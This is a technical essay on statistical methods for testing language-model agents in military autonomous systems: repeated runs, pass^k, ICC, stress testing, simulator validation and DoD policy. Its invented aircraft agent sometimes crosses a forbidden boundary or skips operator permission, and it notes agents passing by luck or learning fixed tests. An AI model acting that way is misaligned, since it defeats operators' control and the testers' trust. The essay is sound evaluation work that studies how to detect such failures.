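| Scenarios with at least one success in five runs | 99.8% | 70% |
| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 1 |

The 17% is 0.7⁵, and the 42% is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, since the success can come on either run.

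B is easier to test because its failures recur, as most of Qwen3.7-Max's did in the cockpit study. If commanders can recognize the bad scenarios beforehand, they can also avoid using B in them. If they can't, A may be more useful, at least for a search. A second aircraft with A would find 70% of the launchers that the first one missed, while a second aircraft with B would miss them all again. This advantage disappears when one failure is enough to do serious harm, such as striking the wrong truck, because sending A a second time only adds another chance of it.

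### pass^k and intraclass correlation

pass^k is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The obvious way to estimate it is to raise each task's observed success rate to the power k. On average this gives too high a result, because a task that happens to go well in testing raises the average by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Bjarnason and colleagues use an estimator without this bias:

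pass^k = (1/N) Σ_i C(c_i, k) / C(m, k)

N is the number of tasks, m the number of runs per task, and c_i the number of successes on task i. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten. If seven of the ten runs succeeded, 21 of those choices contain only successes, so the task contributes 21/252, or 8%. A task with nine successes contributes 50%, and one with four or fewer contributes 0%. For system A, the average contribution over many scenarios is 17%.

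Real agents fall between A and B. In the KTH coding study, Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold solved 63.5% of the tasks on an average attempt and 49.1% on all five attempts. With the same average, an agent like A, which has the same chance of success on every task, would have solved 10% on all five, and an agent like B, whose results always repeat, would have solved 63.5%.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to judge the reliability of a test. The intraclass correlation, ICC, divides the variation in the results into two parts:

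ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The between-task variance, σ_b², measures how much the success rate differs from task to task. The within-task variance, σ_w², measures how much the result changes when the agent repeats a task. For system A, σ_b² is 0 and σ_w² is 0.21. For system B, the two values are reversed.

If two agents have the same success rate, the one with the higher ICC repeats its results more often. For an agent with success rate μ, the probability that two runs of the same task have different results is about 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ICC). Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of two agents that both succeed 73% of the time, with ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. By this formula, two runs of the first agent would differ on about 13% of tasks, and two runs of the second on about 28%.

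Comparing models by intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in results that lies between questions rather than between runs of the same question, can mislead when success rates differ. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a test of general assistants. GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly, with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly, with an ICC of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent. But their published variances imply that two GPT-5 runs of the same question disagreed about 19% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's results hardly varied because it nearly always failed. GPT-5's ICC was higher because some questions were easy for it and others were not, which increased the variance between questions.

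The ICC can also make a very good agent look bad. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time in every scenario, its ICC is 0, the same as A's, although its pass^5 is 95%. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low ICC may only mean that the tasks are too alike, and they recommend reporting accuracy and within-task variance alongside it. Pass^k is easier for a weapons tester to interpret. The simplest thing to publish is the number of successes in each scenario, from which anyone can calculate both measures.

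*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies the ICC to configurations instead of tasks, so a high value means the differences between configurations are not just noise. It also separates whether a run made a genuine attempt from how well the genuine attempts did, which a single score mixes together. The paper counts a run as a genuine attempt if its score clearly beats a trivial solution. In the invented mission, an aircraft that circles at the entry point until its fuel runs low and one that searches the wrong half both find nothing, but an engineer would fix the two failures in different ways.

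### Steady totals, changing results

Two published sets of repeated runs show that similar totals can hide differences in individual results. Su and colleagues ran seven configurations of their coding agent twice on the same 50 tasks at a temperature of 0. In six of the seven, the number of solved tasks changed by 1 to 3, but between 5 and 11 individual tasks changed from solved to unsolved or back. With the full history, for example, the agent solved 37 tasks in the first run and 39 in the second. It solved three tasks only in the first run and five only in the second, so 16% of the results changed. An agent like system A with the same average would have changed about 36% of them.

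In the seventh configuration, the total did change, from 17 solved tasks to 25, and the outcomes of 18 tasks changed. This configuration replaced all but the ten latest tool outputs with placeholders and ran closest to the limit on how much text the model could take in. The amount of variation can therefore differ a lot between configurations of one agent, so a tester can't assume that a figure from one applies to another.

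Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, had agents build web applications in projects of 20 tasks, each depending on the earlier ones. Two runs with MiniMax M2.7 had first-attempt success rates of 18.0% and 16.4%, but 113 of 980 individual results (11.5%) differed between the runs. Two runs with GLM-5 had rates of 25.0% and 22.0%, and 104 of 820 results (12.7%) differed. All four runs used a temperature of 0.

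The runs in each pair were not perfect replicates, because in one of them a diagnostic program gave the agent feedback after a failed first attempt. Yang and colleagues treat every difference in first attempts as noise, since the feedback came later. But a successful second attempt lets the agent go on to tasks that it would otherwise have skipped, so the feedback can affect later first attempts and raise the percentages. The scoring also lowers the percentages, because a project stopped when the agent failed a task twice, and all skipped tasks counted as failures. MiniMax M2.7 can have started only about a third of the tasks in each run, so most of its results had little chance to change.

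Some of the variation was noise. In one database project, first-attempt success fell from 50% to 25% between two runs, even though the diagnostic program was switched off in both. In another project, the agent passed seven tasks on the first attempt in one run and none in the other. Yang and colleagues suspect that an early difference between the runs blocked all the later tasks. A weapons tester can keep a bad flight from spoiling the next one by restoring the same starting state before each flight.

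### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, already routinely repeats long tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes ten attempts by Anthropic's model to take over a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of the 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

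Neither figure alone describes the attempts well. The three complete attempts account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18, well short of the overall average of 22. The institute also published a chart of progress against tokens used, with a shaded band from the worst run to the best, which shows much more than the average does.

A band of this kind depends on the number of runs, because an additional run can widen it but never narrow it. For some of the older models, AISI made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. Their bands could narrow beyond 10 million tokens simply because there were fewer runs, and AISI marks this point on the chart with a dashed line. A tester comparing two systems by their worst run should run both the same number of times.

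In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model, a version saved later in its development, finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The difference between 3 and 6 could easily be chance, but the newer checkpoint also finished another simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both checkpoints had the same name, so a test report that gives only the model's name doesn't identify which distribution the testers sampled.

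The model faced no active defenders in these attacks and no penalty for setting off alarms. Ten attempts from one starting point also provide little evidence about other networks. Still, the institute's practice is close to what a weapons tester would need, because it repeats attempts, measures partial progress and reports the extremes as well as the average.

### Passing for the right reason

A run can succeed even though the agent did nothing that deserves confidence. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, give the example of a self-driving car that avoids a pedestrian. The car may have detected the pedestrian and steered away, or its route planner may have randomly picked a path that missed. They argue that a credible safety case must show that the vehicle passed each type of test by operating safely, not by chance.

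They also point out that when a test has no single correct answer, a program has to decide whether each response was acceptable. That program is then itself safety-critical, because if it accepts a dangerous response, so will the tester. Rabanser and colleagues, who used a language model to look for rule violations in their agents' records, list the reliability of this judge as a limitation of their study.

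Researchers have recently tried to measure how often software agents succeed by luck. *AgentLens* (2026) graded 1,136 successful coding runs by how the agent worked, and classed 229 as ideal, 785 as solid and 122 (10.7%) as lucky. *ClawTrack* (2026) describes a run with a perfect result but a process score of only 0.38, in which the agent spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it came across the answer.

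A run can be messy without being lucky, though. An aircraft searching for a hidden launcher will spend much of its time where there is none, and so would a good crew. *AgentLens* partly allows for this by distinguishing lucky runs from efficient ones that take an unusual but valid route.

Repeated runs test more directly whether the agent succeeded by luck. If it found the launcher only because of a lucky random draw, it will often miss the launcher in other runs of the same scenario. But repeated runs can't expose luck that is built into the scenario. Suppose the invented launcher stands beside a shed, and the agent mistakes the shed for the launcher. It will report the right position every time, with a pass^5 of 100%. The tester would discover the mistake only by flying a second scenario with the shed but no launcher. Koopman and colleagues recommend varying every relevant part of a test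 for a related reason, which is that a system can learn to pass a fixed test.

### Grouping runs by plan

Outcomes and violations are fairly easy to count, but the kind of plan an agent followed is harder to define. For the invented mission, a simple rule would be enough, such as whether the aircraft entered the woods or reached the eastern end of the road first. Such a rule works if the tester knows beforehand which choices matter. Otherwise, a program can look for groups of similar trajectories.

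*Learning from the Test* (2026) groups the trajectories of agents that learned by trial and error and contain no language model. It starts with each trajectory in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It measures how close two trajectories are with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence to match the other, so two aircraft that follow the same route at different speeds would count as similar. The tester sets the distance beyond which groups stay separate.

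Among runs that began in situations known to cause failures, the method found only 3 or 4 patterns for a car that has to rock its way out of a valley. It found hundreds for a simulated two-legged walker, even at the loosest of three settings. A count such as "the agent has four kinds of plan" depends on the method's setting as well as on the agent, so it means little unless the setting is also reported.

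*Divergent Paths* (2026) first groups the steps in language-model agents' runs, using numerical representations of the actions and observations. Each group becomes a point on a map of the task, and each run becomes a path between points, which preserves the order of events. In a medical test, the researchers removed the last step of each run because it contained the diagnosis, and the program could have used the diagnosis to separate successes from failures. A weapons tester would similarly have to leave out the final report when checking whether a plan predicts success.

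Grouping is poor at finding rare behavior, though it finds common behavior well. *Divergent Paths* requires at least five similar steps to form a group, so something an agent did only once can't have its own group. In an example from *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), a program sorted the final answers of 98 repeated runs into groups of 58 and 37, leaving three that resembled no others. The user treated those three as negligible. That may be reasonable for office software, but in a weapons test a person should start by reading the runs that fit no group.

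### Two hundred invented flights

Suppose testers fly the invented search mission 200 times in a simulator, with the same scenario and configuration but new random draws each time. The launcher is in the woods and the fuel truck is on the road. The aircraft must not leave the search area. As in the earlier example, the agent's first choice is the road 62% of the time. All the numbers are made up.

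| Ending | All runs | Share | Woods first | Road first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct report of the launcher | 152 | 76% | 72 | 80 |
| Timeout: search fuel used up, nothing found | 36 | 18% | 2 | 34 |
| Wrong report of another vehicle | 11 | 5.5% | 1 | 10 |
| Departure from the search area | 1 | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 100% | 76 | 124 |

The 76% is an average across flights that took two different routes. The aircraft reported the launcher correctly in 95% of runs when it went to the woods first and in 65% when it went to the road first. Ten of the eleven wrong reports came from flights that started with the road, where the truck is.

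An engineer who wants more repeatable behavior might lower the temperature to 0, so that the agent always starts with the road. If nothing else changed, the success rate would fall from 76% to about 65%. If the launcher were on the road instead, the same change might well improve the results, so the testers can't choose a temperature from this table alone.

Some correct reports would also come too late if, as in the earlier example, the launcher's crew drove away at minute 25. Suppose the median report comes at minute 17 in the flights that started with the woods and at minute 28 in those that started with the road. At least 40 of the 152 correct reports are then too late, and the share of flights that produce a correct report in time drops to 56% or less.

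In the only run with a departure, the agent sent the aircraft across the northern boundary to get a better view of a clearing, then found the launcher and reported its position correctly. A program that checked only the final report would have counted 153 successes and no violations. The testers gave this run a separate row in their table because they had decided beforehand that a forbidden event overrides the outcome.

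## How many runs are needed, and of which scenarios

One departure in 200 flights is a rate of 0.5%, but the next 200 flights of the invented mission could easily have three departures or none. An upper limit that the true rate is unlikely to exceed would be more useful to a commander. This limit is easiest to calculate for a failure that never occurred in the test.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 5% of the time would get through 59 runs without a failure only 4.8% of the time. A tester who sees 59 clean runs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. To get the number of runs for any other rate, set the chance of a clean series to 0.05 and solve for n:

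n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same limits, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass a 299-run test at most 5% of the time. An agent that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to have a failure rate below 1%, because that probability also depends on the failure rates such agents usually have.

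The rule often rejects agents that meet the limit. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, will fail at least once in 299 runs 78% of the time. To reject fewer such agents, a tester can instead allow one failure in 473 runs or two in 628, which supports the same claim that the rate is below 1%. The tester has to choose the plan before the test starts.

For the departure in the invented mission, the tester looks for the rate at which one failure or none in 200 runs would have a 5% chance:

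(1 − p)^200 + 200 × p × (1 − p)^199 = 0.05

The term (1 − p)^200 is the chance of no failure, and the rest is the chance of exactly one, on any of the 200 flights. Solving for p gives just under 2.4%, so the testers can't rule out that the aircraft leaves the search area on one flight in 43. If it had never left during the tests, the upper limit on p would have been 1.5%.

### What counts as a run

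These formulas work only if the runs are comparable. Karen O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the US Army Evaluation Center, explains the conditions in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (2025), a survey for military testers. Pass-or-fail trials must be independent, so that an earlier trial can't affect a later one, and interchangeable, so that they all measure the same thing. Otherwise, the confidence intervals can be misleading. Her examples are systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, but the same conditions apply to an aircraft.

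An agent that keeps notes from one flight to the next breaks the first condition, that runs be independent. If the invented agent remembers finding the launcher in the woods, it will probably go there again, and the tester will learn much less from 200 flights than from 200 fresh starts. Reruns with the same seed are not independent either. O'Brien also advises testers to hold the system fixed during a test and repeat the test after an update. If testers change the agent's prompt after run 150, they can't add the next 149 runs to the first 150 to reach 299.

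Each run also has to be judged for whether it contained a failure. O'Brien warns that when a language model is the judge, the score depends on the judge's errors as well as those of the system being tested. If the judge overlooks one violation in five, 299 clean verdicts support the claim that the violation rate is below 1.25%, not below 1%. If it wrongly reports a violation in 1% of clean runs, it will produce about three false alarms in 299 runs. A person can check those by reading the records. Overlooked violations are the bigger problem, because nobody has a reason to read those runs.

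### Stopping early

A tester who sees four failures in the first eleven runs has little reason to finish a series of 50. In sequential testing, the tester decides after every run whether to accept the system, reject it or continue. According to the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), the statistician Abraham Wald developed the method during the Second World War, when the US Navy wanted to find out as cheaply as possible how likely an anti-aircraft gun was to hit a dive bomber coming straight at it.

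Wald's test works like this:

1. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁.
2. The tester starts with a ratio of 1. After each clean run, the tester multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), and after each failure by p₁/p₀. The result measures how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results so far than the acceptable one does.
3. If the ratio reaches 19, the tester rejects the system. If it falls to 1/19, the tester accepts it. Between these values, the test continues. The 19 is 0.95/0.05, which keeps the risk of each kind of wrong decision at about 5%.

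Suppose the testers of the invented mission regard a departure rate of 0.5% as acceptable and 2% as unacceptable. Each clean flight multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.985, and each departure multiplies it by 4. The testers would reject the agent if there were three departures within the first 82 flights. They could accept it after 194 flights with no departures, or after 287 if there was one departure in the first 194 and none after it.

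A fixed-length test with the same two risks would need more than 500 flights. The sequential test would take about 320 on average if the true rate were 0.5%, and fewer if it were 2%.

The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook gives an example with a larger reduction in runs, where the test rejects a system after 4 failures in 11 runs and a fixed test would take 50. The reduction is this large because the system failed so often. A sequential test rejects bad agents quickly, but it can't establish a very low failure rate without a long series of runs with no failures. The 194 flights are more than the 149 that the zero-failure rule requires for a limit of 2%. However, the sequential test would wrongly reject an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% only about 5% of the time, compared with 53% under the zero-failure rule.

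The stopping rule has to be part of the plan. If a developer flies batches of 59 runs until one has no failures, and counts only that batch, an agent that fails on 5% of flights would have a 22% chance of passing within five batches. A claim that the failure rate is below 5% would then have far less support than the formula suggests.

### Behavior nobody has seen yet

A tester can set a limit for departures only after thinking of departures as something to count. The agent may also do things that nobody has thought of. Good–Turing estimation, which carries the names of the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of how likely that is:

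chance that the next run shows a new behavior ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of runs and N₁ is the number of behaviors that occurred in exactly one of them. The formula works because a tester who compares each of the 200 flights with the other 199 will find N₁ flights that show something new, meaning a behavior that occurs in none of the others. The next flight should therefore show something new with a probability of about N₁/200.

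Suppose the testers sort the 200 invented flights by the most unusual thing the agent did in each, and six kinds of behavior occur only once. One of the six is the departure, and another is sending three reports of the same truck. The estimate is 6/200, so about 3% of further flights would show a kind of behavior the testers have not seen. If the testers sort the flights only by how they ended, the departure is the only ending that occurs once, and the estimate is 1/200, or 0.5%.

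As the example shows, the result depends on how finely the testers sort the flights. If they counted every difference in wording, all 200 flights would be unique and the estimate would be 100%, which would be true but useless. The estimate also does not show whether the new behavior would be dangerous. If no behavior occurred exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic because a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of flights has an 82% chance of not appearing in 200 flights.

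O'Brien suggests a similar check for question-answering systems. The tester repeats one prompt and plots the number of different answers against the number of repetitions. If the curve is still climbing at the end, more repetitions would probably produce new answers. She adds that variety may be harmless as long as the system does not switch between acceptable and unacceptable answers, and advises testers to mark each answer as one or the other.

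### More scenarios or more repetitions

All these results apply only to the scenario the testers flew. If they fly the invented mission 299 times with the launcher in one clearing and see no failure, they have good evidence about that clearing but hardly any about a launcher beside a farmhouse.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells military testers that repeating identical conditions yields "some data on the variability in the system" but does not characterize the system across the conditions it could meet. It recommends a series of tests that covers those conditions. Weather, terrain, other traffic, friendly forces and the enemy's actions could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways.

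A formula shows when this advice is right. Suppose a tester draws S scenarios at random from the conditions expected in use and runs each of them R times. The average success rate then has the variance

variance = σ_b² / S + σ_w² / (S × R)

As in the intraclass correlation, σ_b² is the variance between scenarios and σ_w² the variance within a scenario. More runs of the same scenarios reduce only the σ_w² term, while more scenarios reduce both terms. If the total number of runs, S × R, is fixed, the tester gets the smallest variance by running as many scenarios as possible, once each.

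The table gives the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, for 100 runs of each of three systems. System A has a 70% chance of success in every scenario. System B always succeeds in 70% of scenarios and always fails in the others. The third system is halfway between them, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

| Scenarios × runs of each | System A | Halfway | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
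| 100 × 1 | 4.6 points | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 50 × 2 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| 20 × 5 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| 10 × 10 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 14.5 |

For system B, a repetition gives no new information, so 20 scenarios with five runs each are only as informative as 20 runs. For system A, it makes no difference how the tester divides the runs among scenarios. Spreading the runs over more scenarios is never worse, and a tester usually doesn't know beforehand which kind of system is being tested. The guidebook's advice is therefore correct for estimating an average.

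The advantage is even clearer for failures that depend on the scenario. Suppose one scenario in 200 contains a shed that the invented agent always mistakes for a launcher. A tester who flies 299 different random scenarios has a 78% chance of including such a shed, compared with 0.5% for one who flies a single random scenario 299 times. If all 299 different scenarios go well, the tester can also make the more useful claim that the failure rate, averaged over the conditions of use, is below 1%. The agent could still fail every time in one rare kind of place.

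Repetition can make sense if a new scenario is expensive. On a real range, the crew may need a day to move the targets but only an hour for another flight. If setting up a scenario costs k times as much as one run, the best number of runs in each is roughly

R = √(k × σ_w² / σ_b²)

If setting up a scenario costs as much as four flights, the tester should fly each scenario twice for the halfway system, whose two variances are equal. In a simulator, setting up a new scenario costs almost nothing, so R falls to its minimum of one.

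### Choosing the scenarios

To draw scenarios at random from the conditions of use, testers need to know how common those conditions are. They often don't, so they may prefer to spread the scenarios evenly over everything that could occur. The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook describes several designs for this. In a Latin hypercube with ten scenarios, software divides the range of each numerical condition, such as wind speed or visibility, into ten parts. It then chooses ten combinations in which each part of each range occurs exactly once. Some of these sets are poor, for example if strong wind always comes with bad visibility, so the software should also keep the scenarios as far apart as possible.

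As a rule of thumb, the guidebook suggests at least ten scenarios for each condition that varies. If some conditions are categories, such as day or night, the tester multiplies ten by the number of numerical conditions and by the number of combinations of categories. The invented mission has eight numerical conditions and three yes-or-no ones, which can be combined in eight ways, so it would need 10 × 8 × 8 = 640 scenarios. The guidebook treats this as a starting point and recommends more if the results change rapidly with the conditions. A language-model agent that switches from the road to the woods because of a small change in its input would probably need more.

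When test runs are spread evenly across scenarios, their proportions no longer match how often each scenario occurs in real use. If storms make up 20% of the test scenarios but only 2% of real flights, the tester has to cut the weight of the storm results to a tenth before calculating an average, and adjust the weights of the other results too.

Designed experiments can also find which conditions matter with few runs. The guidebook's example is a test of a system that uses a laser to turn missiles away from helicopters. If effects are twice as large as the random noise, 34 runs are enough to detect the main effects and their pairwise interactions with a probability of 80%. But 34 runs without a violation would only support a violation rate below 8.4%, so a design that finds large effects efficiently may reveal very little about rare violations.

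### Claims that need repeated runs

One run per scenario can't distinguish system A from system B, however many scenarios there are. Any claim about how often the result changes from run to run, including a pass^k figure, therefore needs at least two runs of some scenarios.

Few scenarios need to be repeated. A tester with 100 runs could fly 60 scenarios once and 20 twice, instead of 100 scenarios once each. This would raise the standard error for system B only from 4.6 to 5.1 points. System A would give different results in about eight of the 20 repeated scenarios, and system B in none.

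Repeated runs are also necessary when one scenario matters by itself. A commander may want to know how often the agent skips the request for permission when its fuel is low, an operator is slow to answer and the launcher is about to leave. The commander can't learn this from a low average over all scenarios, so the tester has to repeat this scenario. The zero-failure rule gives the number of runs.

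Confirming a repair also takes repeated runs. Suppose an agent failed on 10% of runs in a certain scenario, and engineers believe they have fixed the fault. One run without a failure is weak evidence, because the old version had a 90% chance of the same result. Testers need 29 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is now below 10%.

Comparisons on a fixed list of tasks need many runs too. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each of two coding agents would give an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between them, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With the median spread in their data, a difference of two percentage points takes about 9 runs per agent and a difference of one point takes 36, rising to 51 with the largest spread they observed. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so 36 runs require 18,000 attempts per agent. The choice of tasks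 adds no uncertainty, because both agents face the same list and the claim is only about that list. The remaining noise comes from the agents, and repeating the tasks reduces it.

The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook recommends repeated runs for simulations with a lot of randomness, such as those with a human in the loop. A deterministic simulation doesn't need them, since every run would be the same. A simulator that contains a language-model agent belongs with the random ones if the seed varies from run to run, even if its weather and physics are deterministic.

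### Too few flights

A test team can't make enough real flights to reach the numbers in the zero-failure table for a rare failure. If it flew the invented mission four times a day, it would need 75 working days for 299 flights and about three years for 2,995. If the developer updated the model during that time, the count would start again. The flights also wouldn't be true replicates, because the wind and light change during the day.

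According to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, the most accurate tests, such as operational ones, are slow and expensive and can cover only a few circumstances, while the methods that cover many have to simplify. The guidebook therefore recommends doing large numbers of simulated runs and checking them with a small number of accurate tests. It mentions simulations that run faster than real time and examine an autonomous system in trillions of scenarios.

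Trillions of simulated missions would take impractically long with a current language-model agent. If the invented agent makes 50 decisions per mission and the model needs two seconds for each, a mission takes at least 100 seconds of computing, even if the simulator takes no time. One copy of the model could fly 2,995 missions in about three and a half days, and a hundred copies could fly a million in 12 days. Ten thousand copies would need more than 300 years to fly a trillion.

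A faster computer would help, but it could change the agent's behavior. According to the guidebook, some autonomy software runs properly only in real time, so speeding it up can make the simulation less realistic. The simulator also has to reproduce the delays of the aircraft's own computer, since they affect what the camera captures.

The guidebook also suggests using the large batches to find conditions in which the system always fails or easily succeeds, and concentrating the expensive tests on the rest. This is a good way to learn where the limits are, but the remaining tests are no longer a representative sample of the conditions in use. Their success rate can't be taken as the weapon's unless the tester corrects for the selection.

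### Looking for rare failures in a simulator

Suppose the invented agent runs its aircraft out of fuel on one flight in 10,000. A million simulated flights would contain about a hundred such failures, but there would be a 74% chance that 3,000 flights contained none. Two methods make better use of the runs.

Importance splitting breaks a rare event into stages that are less rare. It works as follows, with made-up numbers:

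1. The tester defines stages on the way to the failure. Here, the aircraft starts to use its fuel reserve while still searching, then uses up half the reserve, then runs out of fuel.
2. The simulator flies 1,000 missions from the start. In 100 of them, the aircraft starts to use its reserve, so the probability of this stage is 0.1. The simulator saves the complete situation at that moment in each of these runs.
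3. The simulator continues ten times from each of the 100 saved situations, with new random draws. In 50 of these 1,000 continuations, the aircraft uses up half the reserve, which gives a probability of 0.05. The simulator saves these 50 situations too.
4. It continues 20 times from each of them. The aircraft runs out of fuel in 20 of the 1,000 continuations, a probability of 0.02.
5. The tester multiplies the three probabilities: 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or one flight in 10,000.

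The tester has run 1,000 complete flights and 2,000 partial ones and has 20 examples of the failure to study. Ordinary simulation would have needed about 200,000 flights to produce that many. The estimate is less certain than it would be with 20 independent examples, because several of these may come from the same saved situation.

With a language-model agent, the saved situation must include all the text the model has received so far. The continuations also need fresh randomness. If the model runs at temperature 0 with repeatable arithmetic, and nothing in the simulated world varies, all 20 continuations will be identical and the method fails.

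Splitting also requires the event to develop in stages. Fuel runs down gradually, but an agent may go from waiting for permission to acting without it in a single decision. A tester who controls the model could instead record the probability it assigns to the forbidden command each time, then average it over many runs. In principle, this can detect a one-in-a-thousand chance without waiting for the event to happen. It helps less if the model reasons at length before it acts, because by the end of the reasoning the probability may already be close to zero or one.

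Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail:

1. The tester lists the disturbances that a search program may control, such as gusts of wind, clouds, passing trucks and delays in the model's answers, and assigns each a probability.
2. The search program flies a simulated mission and chooses a disturbance at every step.
3. The mission gets a score. A failure earns a large bonus, and a near miss scores better than an uneventful flight. The program also adds the logarithms of the probabilities of the disturbances, which lowers the score for unlikely ones.
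4. The program uses the scores to choose better disturbances for the next mission, and repeats this many times.

Three disturbances that each have a probability of 1/10 together lower the score as much as one with a probability of 1/1,000, since 3 × ln(0.1) = ln(0.001) ≈ −6.9. The scoring therefore does not favor a rare storm over three more common disturbances.

Stress testing produces examples of failure, not a failure rate, because the program deliberately searches for conditions that cause failures. With a language-model agent, a failure that seems to result from a disturbance may instead result from an unlucky random draw, so the tester should repeat each example with the same disturbances and new draws. Failure in 40 of 50 repetitions shows a real weakness, while a single failure may be a rare event that can happen under any conditions.

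### Checking the simulator

A simulated failure rate is only as reliable as the simulator. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook uses the term "reality gap" for what a simulated environment leaves out, such as real-world uncertainties and interactions. Engineers therefore validate a simulator by comparing its results with real ones before they rely on it.

With a language-model agent, even a perfect simulator would fail a test that compares the trajectory of a real mission with that of the same mission in simulation. Two real flights from the same start can go to opposite ends of the search area, so a simulated flight and a real one can too. According to the guidebook, when an accurate test conflicts with the large simulated batches, the models behind the simulation are usually flawed. A single conflict is weaker evidence with this kind of agent, because an agent that succeeds in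 95% of simulated flights should still fail on one real flight in twenty if the simulator is accurate.

The tester has to compare whole distributions instead, not just their averages. Suppose the invented agent always reports the launcher at minute 22 in the simulator. On real flights, it reports at minute 12 half of the time and at minute 32 the other half. The averages are the same, but the simulated runs don't show that the agent follows two different plans. The autonomy guidebook advises testers to compare the variability of live and simulated results as well as their means.

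The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the methods in the Department of Defense's simulation guidebook, would catch this difference. For every minute, the tester works out the share of simulated reports that have arrived by then and the share of real ones. The largest gap between the two shares is D. The difference counts as statistically significant at the 5% level if D is larger than

1.358 × √((m + n) / (m × n))

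where m is the number of simulated runs and n the number of real ones. With 200 simulated flights and 20 real ones, the limit is about 0.32. In the example, half of the real reports have arrived by minute 12 and none of the simulated ones, so D is 0.5 and the tester would reject the simulator. A gap of 0.25 would go unnoticed. More simulated flights hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only lower the limit to 0.30. The real flights are the bottleneck.

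For pass-or-fail results, the guidebook describes Fisher's exact test. In its example, a simulated system succeeds in 8 of 22 runs and the real one in 1 of 4. The test finds no significant difference, so the guidebook concludes that the evidence does not indicate that the simulation is invalid. But with only four real runs, the test had little chance of finding a significant difference. Given the same simulated results, it would have found one only if all four real runs had succeeded.

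An equivalence test prevents a simulator from passing just because there is too little data to reveal a difference. The tester decides beforehand how large a difference is tolerable, and the results have to rule out a larger one. Suppose the invented agent succeeds in 76% of a very large number of simulated flights, and the tester would accept a difference of 10 points. Even if the agent also succeeded in exactly 76% of real flights, the tester would need about 50 of them to be confident that the true difference is within that limit.

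Fifty flights of one scenario would leave all the others unchecked. The guidebook's predicted probability validation is more useful because it can work with a single real flight per scenario. The tester runs each scenario many times in the simulator to estimate its probability of success, then flies each one once and compares the results with the predictions across groups of scenarios. If 20 scenarios each had a predicted probability of 40%, about 8 of the real flights should succeed, although chance alone could easily produce 5 or 11. The tester also checks whether successes are more common in scenarios with higher predictions, because a simulator that predicted 76% for every scenario could be right on average but couldn't distinguish good conditions from bad ones.

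None of these comparisons can directly confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000. If none of 50 real flights ran out of fuel, that would support only a rate below about 6%. But the tester can check the early stages of importance splitting. If the simulator predicts that the invented aircraft starts to use its reserve on 10% of flights, about 5 of the 50 real flights should do so. The later stages are too rare to check against real flights, so the estimate of one in 10,000 still depends on the simulator being accurate in situations that the real aircraft has never been in.

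## What military test policy asks for

The Pentagon's main rules for testing autonomous weapons do not specify how many times testers should repeat a scenario. Some clauses suit a weapon whose behavior varies from run to run, but others make sense only for a weapon that behaves the same way each time. The most detailed of these rules do not apply to language-model agents.

### Directive 3000.09

The basic American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires rigorous verification and validation (checks that engineers built the system correctly and that it suits its purpose) and realistic developmental and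 operational testing for both kinds. It does not apply to unarmed aircraft, so it would cover the invented search aircraft only if that aircraft were armed.

The tests and the operators' training should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will do three things:

- It functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- It completes engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or goes back to the operator.
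- It is robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures.

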